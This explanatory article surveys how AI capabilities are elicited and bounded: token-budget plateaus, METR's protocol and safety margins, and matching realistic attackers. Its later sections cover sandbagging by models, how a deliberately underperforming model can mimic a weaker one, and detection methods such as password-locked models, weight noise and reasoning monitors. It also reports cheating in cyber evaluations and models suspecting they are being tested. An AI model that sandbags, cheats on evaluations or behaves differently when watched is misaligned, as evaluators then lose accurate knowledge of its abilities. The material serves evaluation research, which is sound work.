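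Small tests can meet this condition by luck. FrontierMath had 12 tasks with ten attempts each, so one late success among a model's 120 attempts adds 0.8 percentage points. The curve counts as flat only if no attempt first succeeds in the second half of the budget. If the success rate were really rising by 5 points per tenfold increase in budget, the curve would still count as flat about 16% of the time, even if all the attempts were independent. Reach is even noisier, because the June paper counts a task as within reach if at least two attempts solve it. With five attempts, a task that the model solves 20% of the time would count as within reach only 26% of the time.

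Results can also stay flat for a long time and then jump, as Böhme saw when testing software. If evaluators had counted only complete attacks on The Last Ones, they would have recorded zero at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens. A rule to stop testing once results stopped rising would have ended the search before the first success, at 30 million tokens or more. Counting the 32 steps separately avoids this problem because partial progress shows up earlier, but it works only where evaluators know the steps in advance and the agent has to follow them.

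Even a real plateau holds only for a particular model, scaffold and benchmark. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving, so a budget that was large enough for GPT-5 could be too small for GPT-5.4. Evaluators therefore have to look for the plateau again with each new model, and may have to with each new scaffold, since better tools or further training can also raise scores. McFadyen and colleagues treat weak gains as a property of their testing rules.

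The score at which a model plateaus also matters. On The Last Ones, both Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview levelled off within 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5's score stayed low, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps and had little room to improve. When a model plateaus near the top of a test, evaluators need a harder test.

Cheating can also make the curves rise. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds a shortcut late in a long run raises the curve without showing the skill the task was meant to measure.

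### Plateaus in the MIRI analysis

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) seems to contradict AISI's results. It found that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period. The research was part of a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has proposed an international agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI models. Such a limit would achieve less if people could make a small model far more capable just by letting it run longer, and the paper examined whether they could.

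The analysis used public results from four question-answering benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used, averaged the ten best scores in each band, and repeated this for models released in each half-year.

Each band contains different models, so the trend does not show what happens when one model gets more tokens. A model may use many tokens because it is struggling. Bands with few models also tend to have lower averages, since the ten best of 12 models will usually score worse than the ten best of 100. Either effect could make the line flatten or fall at the high end even if every model improved with a larger budget. In one comparison, Ruiloba Portilla held the model fixed by testing each of two open models at different effort settings, and scores usually rose with effort.

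The token budgets also differ greatly. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. That appears to be the total for the whole benchmark, which would be about 8,000 tokens per question. AISI's cyber tests allowed thousands of times more than that for a single task. On Humanity's Last Exam, which both studies used, McFadyen and colleagues found that no model's score levelled off before 64,000 tokens per question, and that scores rose by about 12 points on average between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Their models could resubmit answers, whereas Ruiloba Portilla left out repeated sampling and says it needs further study.

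The two sets of results agree more than the word "plateau" suggests. When a score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, each extra token adds less than the one before. Across AISI's ranges, returns therefore also diminish, but they don't stop. METR (2026) likewise shows agents' scores levelling off faster than people's as spending increases, and considers this accurate for most tasks today.

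Diminishing returns are reassuring for MIRI's proposal because they mean that replacing training with longer runs takes a lot of compute. But an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs to know where the gains end, and the public data are too sparse to show that. Ruiloba Portilla also found that the budget at which scores peaked generally grew over time, so a plateau from one year is a poor guide to where scores will peak the next.

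### Results from late 2026

In its July summary, AISI promised a further paper that would break the capability curves into their parts and detail the link between tokens and human time. As of late November, the paper was not on AISI's list of publications.

The March ranges have become too easy for newer models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on the institute's hardest range so far. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route through it. Both Astra models got through it each time a run was completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

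According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than the most expensive run on the far simpler tasks in March. A mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, no security team was defending the network, and AISI tested the model with its safeguards against hacking switched off.

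The two Astra models also serve as a kind of positive control, because their success shows that the range wasn't broken or impossible to solve. This makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures better evidence about that model, though they still don't show whether it would have succeeded with a larger budget or a better scaffold.

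## METR's elicitation protocol and its safety margin

In March 2024, METR published a protocol that tries to account for better scaffolds and other improvements without requiring evaluators to make them all. Evaluators improve the agent on one set of tasks and test it on another. They then sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them, and add a safety margin.

METR gave three reasons for measuring more than what the model can do as delivered. People who download or steal a model can train it further. Even if nobody can do that, the users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of its ability, which is harder to hide if evaluators try to bring that ability out.

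### How the protocol sorts failures

Evaluators start with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and they put it in the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the agent can reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its memory. Evaluators then run the development tasks, read what went wrong and sort the failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the model refuses on ethical grounds, a bug cuts off the instructions, or the agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left.
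- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in the task.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks but may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step can run out of tokens, but an agent that checks less may miss its own mistakes.

Under the protocol's stopping rule, evaluators continue this work until they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important causes. This limits the effort but doesn't give a probability of error, since the sixth cause might also have been fixable.

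The evaluators then run the agent on held-out test tasks, which they did not use to improve it. If a failure is spurious, they fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They can treat trade-offs the same way, but real failures still count as failures.

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 test tasks. Of its 60 failures, 15 are spurious, 10 are trade-offs and 35 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score from 40% to 55%, and counting the trade-offs as well raises it to 65%. Both adjusted scores may be too high, because an agent that refused a task might have failed it anyway. But overestimating the agent's ability makes a safety judgement more cautious.

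The 35 real failures are the reason for the safety margin. METR counts a failure as real even when the model has the ability but needs a scaffold that would take a lot of work to build. A "real" failure therefore means that the evaluators found no easy fix, and the model may still be able to do the task.

The protocol also includes checks on the evaluators' work. An agent that does badly even on easy tasks probably needs more elicitation. One that does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks may be too closely tailored to the development tasks. Evaluators should try the whole procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is reasonable. An outside reviewer can read the records of the test runs to check how the evaluators classified each failure.

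At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically, and that they believe the safety margin is sufficient. Honest evaluators can still be wrong, so METR suggested checking both declarations later by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what agents actually achieve.

METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the three groups of failures behave differently. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

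### How much further work added to GPT-4

The protocol doesn't specify how large the safety margin should be. To get a rough idea, METR measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agents improved with further work. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, copying a simple online game and answering science questions with the help of the web. None of the tasks had been used to develop the agents. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

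METR first put successive versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold. The raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. This gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

METR then tried to improve on the June version. It changed the format of the prompts and added tools for planning, editing files, browsing and viewing images. In the most elaborate agent, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

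METR concluded that evaluators should test a model only after someone has trained it to follow instructions and act as an agent. It concluded more tentatively that dramatic improvements are hard to achieve once a developer has done this training competently, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

The measured gain of 8 points is too uncertain to be a good safety margin. Each of the two scores had a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. (The agents attempted the same tasks, so the real range may be narrower.) A cautious safety margin would be the top of that range, but even that would cover only the techniques METR tried. METR could train the model only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it left out several obvious methods, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

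Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the score, while only two of the 195 tasks came from cybersecurity. METR thought dangerous abilities might have more room for easy improvement, because OpenAI had probably put less work into them. On the other hand, METR selected some tasks partly because an earlier agent could sometimes solve them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the estimated gain from OpenAI's training may be too high.

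A poor scaffold can also lower a score. METR tested the same model with versions of AutoGPT and ReAct, two publicly available agent designs, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold. An evaluator who chose one of them would have needed a larger safety margin just to reach METR's starting point.

GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71% in a new scaffold. Adding a 16-point margin to the first score would have given a ceiling of 21%, which is 50 points too low. A team that followed METR's protocol might have found part of the improvement in advance, since the protocol calls for the best available tools. But no one could have predicted a 66-point jump from an experiment made up mostly of question answering.

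Some company policies have used a different kind of margin, which Barnett and Thiergart call a safety buffer. The company tests for easier "precursor" abilities and acts when these appear, hoping that the dangerous ability is still some way off. The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies explicitly discussed such a buffer. The buffer fails if the gap between the precursor and dangerous abilities is smaller than expected, or if they appear together, which can happen when better elicitation unlocks both at once.

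### METR's practice in 2026

METR still separates development from testing. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold for each new model on a small development set and fixes spurious failures there. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. Afterwards, staff look for cheating and check whether the agent had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

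Six failed runs are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If an agent fails all six, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below 39%. This matters less for METR's main result, the time horizon, which combines results from all the tasks.

METR publishes each time horizon with a confidence interval. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to over 12. METR calculates these intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so they show how much the result might change with other tasks or runs. They don't cover what a better scaffold might add, which the safety margin was meant to cover in 2024.

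METR got some evidence on how much the scaffold matters when it moved from its own testing system to AISI's and ran five models on both. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old system, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in the new one. This difference is small compared with the intervals around the estimates, and it almost disappeared on an expanded set of tasks. Still, METR knew about it only because it had run the models on both systems.

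One of the method's main developers described further limits in a METR note (2026). The error bars have usually extended by about a factor of two in each direction, and further for the newest models. The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. It was 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived images poorly.

High scores can also overstate how useful an agent is. In March 2026, METR reported on code changes that recent agents had written for a popular software benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. METR noted that more elicitation or human feedback might improve the agents' work.

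In February, METR (2026) described its expanded task set as "nearly saturated", and since May it has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. When an agent solves almost every task, evaluators have few failures to sort, so they learn little about the limits of its abilities.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Because people have to judge such work, evaluators can't easily repeat the task hundreds of times while they look for a better scaffold. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the abilities most relevant to AI research as "getting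 harder to measure".

### Why no amount of elicitation gives a strict upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart objected to upper bounds in December 2024, arguing that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's abilities as well as possible. This objection applies to METR's protocol, because its stopping rule depends on the evaluators running out of easy fixes, and a different team might know of others.

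Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn while they work. A model might have some of the skills a dangerous task requires and pick up the rest from material in its prompt. Evaluators who test each skill separately would record several failures, and could not easily predict whether the model would learn the missing skills during a real task.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people. Here evaluators need to know only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could do. If the evaluators are better than every relevant attacker at finding dangerous uses, and still find none, they have reason to think the attackers will fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle but think current evaluations very probably fall short of this standard.

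Evaluators can gain an advantage by using methods that attackers lack, such as testing a version of the model without safety training or training it specifically for the dangerous task. This may be enough against amateurs. Governments are harder to match, and evaluators can't easily find out how capable they are because that information is secret. A government might not bother with a model less skilled than its own experts, unless the model makes an attack much cheaper or allows it on a much larger scale.

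The exception doesn't cover a model that causes harm on its own initiative. Such a model might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered, so it would not be enough for evaluators to match human attackers.

### What people can elicit and what a model might do unprompted

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, develops this distinction. It defines elicitation as a procedure for finding an upper bound on how well a model might do at a task in a particular deployment. A procedure is "human-bounding" if it bounds what people could get from the model, and "generalization-bounding" if it bounds what the model might do because something in real use unlocks dangerous behaviour.

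A developer hires a red team to stand in for attackers and bound what they could elicit. The argument depends on how the red team compares with the attackers in labour, skill and tools. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who would try, and each is probably more skilled.

The comparison assumes that the model and the conditions of its use stay fixed. It also has to account for all attackers combined. Suppose a group with a certain budget has a 5% chance of finding a way to get dangerous help from a model. A red team that matches one such group will probably find nothing. But if 50 groups try independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds.

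Bounding what a model might do unprompted takes different assumptions, because the stand-in is now a version of the model that uses its full abilities. Evaluators who rely on prompting first have to list the ways the model might underperform, such as reluctance to cause harm, imitation of human mistakes, and sandbagging. They then have to argue that training the model to be helpful with any request removes most of these behaviours, and that the rest are unlikely.

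Evaluators can instead train the model on tasks like the dangerous one. This works only if the model underperforms on the training tasks in the same way as on the test, and if training removes the problem. The training also has to reward the model's best work. Human graders may not recognise a strategy better than their own, and human demonstrators can teach only what they know how to do.

This can go wrong even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people attempting the same tasks. So an agent trained to copy the human approach might do worse than one that works in its own way, and evaluators would underestimate what the model can do.

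A developer worried about both misuse and the model's own behaviour needs to show that its red team is large enough to outmatch every terrorist and that its graders can recognise the model's best work, because showing one doesn't establish the other.

### Upper bounds that are probably right

Some evaluators accept that nobody can guarantee what a model will never do, but think probabilistic upper bounds are achievable. They would estimate a range for what a model could do with a given amount of further elicitation, and treat the model as dangerous if the top of the range crossed a threshold. The range could account for better methods, for example by including what a group could achieve with $1 million of work four years from now.

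In a hypothetical example, a team's model scores 20% after $10,000 of elicitation, 28% after $100,000 and 36% after $1 million. If each tenfold increase in spending continues to add 8 points, the model would score 44% after $10 million. Suppose that in 95% of earlier forecasts of this kind, the true score was at most 10 points above the forecast. The team could report an upper bound of 54%, which might be acceptable if the danger threshold is 70%.

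This would let evaluators check METR's safety margin, which is currently a guess. If the bounds are right 95% of the time, about one in 20 should turn out too low. The chance of four or more failures among 20 independent forecasts would then be less than 2%, so that many failures would suggest that the method was overconfident.

Forecasts about elicitation are unlikely to be independent, however. A new kind of scaffold can improve many models at once, so 19 accurate forecasts may all come from a period without one, and the twentieth may miss by 60 points. Sceptics also doubt that the result would be more than expert judgement based on past trends.

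The disagreement is largely about how regular the gains from elicitation are. Past forecasts are a good guide to the size of the margin if gains usually come in small steps. But if most of the gains come from rare breakthroughs, evaluators would need a long record to see enough of them. METR's gain of 8 points and Project Naptime's gain of 66, both with versions of GPT-4, don't show which pattern is more typical.

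### Matching a realistic attacker

Company policies use the misuse exception to decide how much elicitation is enough. The evaluators try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would, and if the model still fails, they may stop. Testing can therefore end, and the result gives some assurance about misuse if the evaluators have judged the attackers correctly.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes the same idea. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and under it their elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could realistically achieve.

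*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates twelve companies' policies for catastrophic risks against this criterion and 64 others. The table gives the scores for how well each policy justifies the claim that the company's elicitation matches attackers' efforts, along with scores on three related criteria. A score of 100% means the policy fully meets the criterion.

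| Company | Matches attackers' elicitation | Sets how often to retest | Allows for improvements after training | Tracks changes in outside risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
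| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI scored highest on matching attackers because its policy describes several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledge the need to match realistic attackers and list some methods, but give no quantities. Five companies scored zero. The ratings involve subjective judgement. They also cover what companies have written down, so a company may do more or less than its written policy commits it to.

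Without quantities, no one can use the rule to decide when to stop testing. A company could decide that the realistic attacker is a student with a free weekend or a team of specialists with a year and $10 million. Both fit the rule's wording but require very different amounts of testing, so an outsider can't check whether the company has followed its own rule. This may matter in court, because a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

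### When methods improve after the test

A red team can match only the attackers who exist at the time of testing. Someone may publish a better scaffold or training method a month after the model's release, and attackers with the same skill and budget can then achieve more. Elicitation can also become cheaper. A result can therefore go out of date even if the evaluators applied the rule correctly.

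Redwood Research suggests that developers either forecast the improvements and allow for them in advance, or repeat the evaluation as methods improve. The red team will never be as inventive as all the world's AI researchers, but it can read the same publications as the terrorists it stands in for. If a new method makes the model dangerous, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

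How well repeated testing works depends on how often it happens. Microsoft's policy commits it to retesting models at least every six months, partly to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. If a powerful method appears one month after a test, attackers could have five months to use it before the next test. OpenAI scored highest on matching attackers' efforts but zero on specifying how often it will test. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on tracking changes in outside risks, which include attackers' abilities and the falling cost of elicitation.

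Retesting also relies on the developer still controlling the model. If the weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public or stolen, attackers can remove the safety training and fine-tune the model themselves. Evaluators then lose most of the advantage that the misuse exception depends on. They can still repeat the test and warn people about what they find, but the developer can't withdraw copies already on other people's computers.

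The only remaining option is to forecast how much a public model will improve after release. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could build a stand-in for the whole community of machine-learning researchers, who may keep improving the model for years. The safety margin has to be large enough on the day of release to cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

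## Models that score below their ability

A model may fail a test it could pass because its evaluators haven't found a good enough way to use it, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Better scaffolds, larger token budgets and more attempts help with the first problem, since each may bring out the ability. They may do nothing about sandbagging, because a model can keep underperforming however many times it is prompted.

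The possibility that a model is holding back limits how much evaluators can conclude from repeated failures, as does the possibility that their prompts can't bring the ability out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable model would hold back in every test. Evaluators who start with a 50% belief that the model has the ability can't get below about 9%, however many tests it fails. To go lower, they need evidence about whether the model is holding back.

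### What an evaluator can tell apart

Ahmed Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (October 2026) examines what an evaluator can learn from a model's replies if the model might not be trying. In this theory, every agent, whether a model or an evaluator, has a partition, which sorts inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart. An agent's reply depends only on which group an input falls into.

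An example with four computer programs shows how this works. Some of the programs contain a crude security flaw, and some contain a subtle one. The evaluator notices only crude flaws, so programs 1 and 2 look the same to the evaluator, as do programs 3 and 4. The test question is whether a program contains a crude flaw. Three models take the test: an expert that can tell all four programs apart, a peer that makes the same distinctions as the evaluator, and a novice that can't tell any of them apart.

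| Program | Flaws | Correct answer | Expert | Peer | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | subtle | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | crude | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | crude and subtle | yes | yes | yes | no |

The novice has to give the same answer every time, so it gets two programs wrong even at full effort. The expert and the peer both get full marks, and their answers don't show which of them can detect subtle flaws.

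There are 15 ways to sort four programs into groups. A perfect score rules out the 11 that put a program with a crude flaw in the same group as one without. The remaining four include the expert's grouping, so a perfect score sets a minimum on what the model can tell apart but no maximum. Mahran proves this in general and calls it the one-sided bound.

If the evaluator knew that the model passes whenever it can, a failure would put an upper limit on the model's ability by ruling out the four partitions that allow a pass. But the expert could also answer "no" four times and produce the same record as the novice. Without an assumption about the model's cooperation, a failure leaves all 15 partitions possible.

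A harder test doesn't solve the problem. A second evaluator, who sees both kinds of flaw, could ask which programs contain a subtle one. An honest expert would pass and an honest peer would fail, but an expert that gave the peer's answers would fail on the same programs as the peer. If a model reproduces a weaker model's replies exactly, nobody who sees only the replies can tell the two apart. A more capable evaluator can notice an inexact copy, but learns only that the model differs from that particular weaker model, and some other honest model might give the same replies.

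Mahran also shows that no test the evaluator can grade reveals more than the "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that looks identical to it from the evaluator's view. For example, the first evaluator would accept program 1 as a reply to program 2. A model that can pass this test on every input can tell apart everything the evaluator can.

If evaluators treated a surprisingly poor result as a sign of hidden ability, they would flag the honest novice in the example and clear an expert that answered like the peer. A detector tested only on models known to be concealing something can therefore seem to work until someone tries it on models that are simply weak.

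The theorem covers only the replies of an unchanged model, so evaluators have two other options. They can change the model, for example by training it further, since the result is a different system and may not hold back. They can also observe something the model doesn't control, for example by using a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity. If the probe finds different activity for programs 1 and 2, the model registers a difference between them, whatever it answers. The probe may also miss a difference, so finding the same activity doesn't show that the model registers none.

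### How well the assumptions fit real models

The result about exact imitation is almost true by definition, because someone who sees only replies cannot distinguish two systems that always give the same ones. How much it matters depends on whether a real model could imitate another system exactly, which is harder than the theory suggests.

Mahran proves that a suitable pattern of replies exists but does not show that the model can find or compute it. In the example, the expert has to copy only four answers. To copy a weaker model on thousands of varied questions, a model would have to know which ones the weaker model gets wrong and what its mistakes look like. A sharp enough evaluator could notice any slip in the imitation.

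The theory also assumes that a model's replies don't depend on earlier inputs, so the same input always gets the same reply. An evaluator can treat a whole conversation as one input, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks still violates this assumption. Random word choice is a smaller problem. The theory counts the random seed as part of the input, but if evaluators can't fix the seed, a weak model may pass by luck. If a model can't tell apart two inputs that the evaluator can, the model has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing the echo test on both. With five tries at each input, its chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 1,024.

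The theory's most important limit is that it covers only telling inputs apart, not doing anything useful with them. A program that copies its input passes the echo test perfectly and has no other skill. Similarly, a model may distinguish a flawed program from a sound one and still be unable to exploit the flaw. But a model that can't tell two cases apart must get one of them wrong if they need different answers. A developer could therefore rule out a dangerous ability by showing that the model can't make a distinction the ability requires, though showing this from replies alone again depends on the model's cooperation.

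### Ability relative to an evaluator

In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argued that a claim about a model's ability means little without a description of the evaluator. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a sequence counts as pseudorandom if a given observer can't distinguish it from a truly random one. A coin toss, for example, looks random to someone watching it, but not to someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land.

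In their definition, a capability μ is an ideal source of acceptable answers. An evaluator *e* puts questions to a black box, which contains either the model *g* or the ideal source, and then accepts or rejects it. The evaluator may choose each question in light of earlier answers. The measure of how well the evaluator separates the two is

dist_e(*g*, μ) = |Pr(*e* accepts *g*) − Pr(*e* accepts μ)|.

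If the evaluator accepts the ideal source 95% of the time and the model 70% of the time, the distance is 0.25. Murty and colleagues then suppose that one person builds a model and another builds an evaluator, each from a limited number of examples of the capability. They call the model-building method pseudointelligent, relative to the evaluator-building method, if the distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every capability in a chosen class.

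The result therefore depends partly on the evaluator's resources, including the number of examples, the variety of evaluators that the method can produce, and the computing power available for choosing questions and judging answers. Murty and colleagues conclude that developers who spend more on models should also spend more on evaluation. They add that an evaluator derived from a model can't support a claim about that model's intelligence. They give no formula for how much evaluation is enough, leaving that to future work.

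Pseudointelligence guards against overestimating a model's ability, for instance when the model has learned a shortcut that a simple test doesn't catch. Giving the evaluator more resources directly helps it detect such cases. The framework is much less useful for ruling out an ability. A capable model that gives wrong answers on purpose is easy to distinguish from the ideal source, so the evaluator correctly reports that it does not behave like a capable model. The definition doesn't address whether the model could behave like one.

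### Experiments with a known answer

To find out whether evaluators can detect sandbagging, researchers build models whose true ability they know. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested "password-locked" models, which perform at full strength only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can therefore measure a model's true ability by including the password. As Mahran recounts, Greenblatt's team found that training such a model on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues reported in 2025 that prompting alone recovered it on multiple-choice questions, but that one of their models needed further training to recover it on a programming task.

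Also in 2025, Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Noise lowers the score of a model that isn't deliberately underperforming. If a model is, noise can disrupt the underperformance before it damages the underlying skill, which raises the score. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark in which the model was instructed to underperform. The researchers cautioned that the effect may be weaker on harder benchmarks. If so, noise would be least reliable for the difficult, dangerous tasks where evaluators most need it.

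Another approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel prompted models to sandbag and had a second model check their reasoning and answers for signs of it. Of the successful sandbagging attempts, the monitor missed 2–6% when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did. These results may be too optimistic, because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

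These experiments mostly tested whether a method could expose a model that was holding back. An evaluator must also avoid accusing honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game that tested this, run by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research non-profit. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and the other three were benign but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming.

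The rules required each sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password, and each benign model to stay within 5 points of the original model's score. To win, the blue team had to assign at least 90% confidence that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% that each benign one was, and give understandable evidence for every accusation.

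In the first phase, the blue team could spend 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes that look for signs of deception. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign ones, so it classified one model out of five correctly. If it had called all five benign, it would have been right about three.

The methods that relied on transcripts and prompts did worst. Probes did better and correctly flagged deception in one sandbagging model, but they also flagged the benign models' odd habits. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in earlier research, where probes' results varied between models and generalized poorly to other types of deception.

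In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. This helped the team find the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. However, such training sometimes also raised the scores of benign models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

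Evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous ability don't need to know why a model's first score was low. They can train every model in this way and use the higher score. If an honest model also improves, the evaluation at worst errs on the side of caution. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for the short term.

The evidence for it is limited, though, because two recoveries out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails on as many as 78% of such models. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't recover the hidden ability, nor did training them on tasks where they weren't sandbagging. Evaluators therefore need a correct demonstration of the task being tested. They can write one for a science exam, but perhaps not for an attack that nobody has carried out, and a developer testing the world's most capable model has no stronger model to generate one.

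### Whether built models resemble real ones

A model built to underperform may be easier or harder to expose than one that would do so unprompted, and Taylor and colleagues give reasons for both. Their red team trained the behaviour in directly, so the models never had to reason about it in writing, which left no evidence for a monitor that reads reasoning. A model that worked out for itself when to hold back might leave evidence in its reasoning. On the other hand, one demonstration may be enough to undo a simple lock, while a model that held back for its own reasons might adapt to evaluators' attempts to elicit the ability.

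Models deliberately built to underperform are a fair stand-in for a model that a dishonest developer has rigged to pass a safety test. They are a weaker guide to accidental underperformance. Taylor and colleagues describe how accidental underperformance could arise when a developer trains a model to stop refusing requests. If the training penalizes only open refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead.

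A few experiments have come closer to testing whether models underperform without being prompted to. In work from 2024 that Mahran cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus appear to have underperformed on a test without being given a goal that called for it. In a similar experiment, Tice's team told Mistral Large to do its best but had it come across a note that gave it an incentive to score low. The model solved about 20 of 30 school mathematics problems, but it solved all 30 in two runs with added noise. The team did not establish why it had underperformed.

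*Propensities Please* (2026) includes a test in which models learn that they will lose some of their abilities if they score high. The paper notes that sandbagging is harder to detect than other misbehaviour because it has to be measured against the model's true ability, which may be unknown. A researcher who weakens a public model can compare it with the original, but evaluators of a new frontier model have no such baseline.

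### Models that suspect a test

To underperform only on tests, a model has to tell them apart from ordinary use. In Mahran's terms, its partition must put tests and real requests in different groups. A model that can't do this must behave the same way in both, so evaluators would have good reason to trust their results, as long as the test tasks were like the real ones.

Current models seem good at telling tests from real use. In an AISI study of sabotage, every model tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use when asked. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the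 evaluators were reading it.

To interpret the 96% figure, evaluators need to know how much more often the model suspects a test during tests than during conversations with real users, and whether the suspicion changes what it does. If the model also wondered about tests in 96% of its conversations with real users, its suspicion would hardly help it treat the two differently. A model may also consider the possibility that it is being tested and dismiss it.

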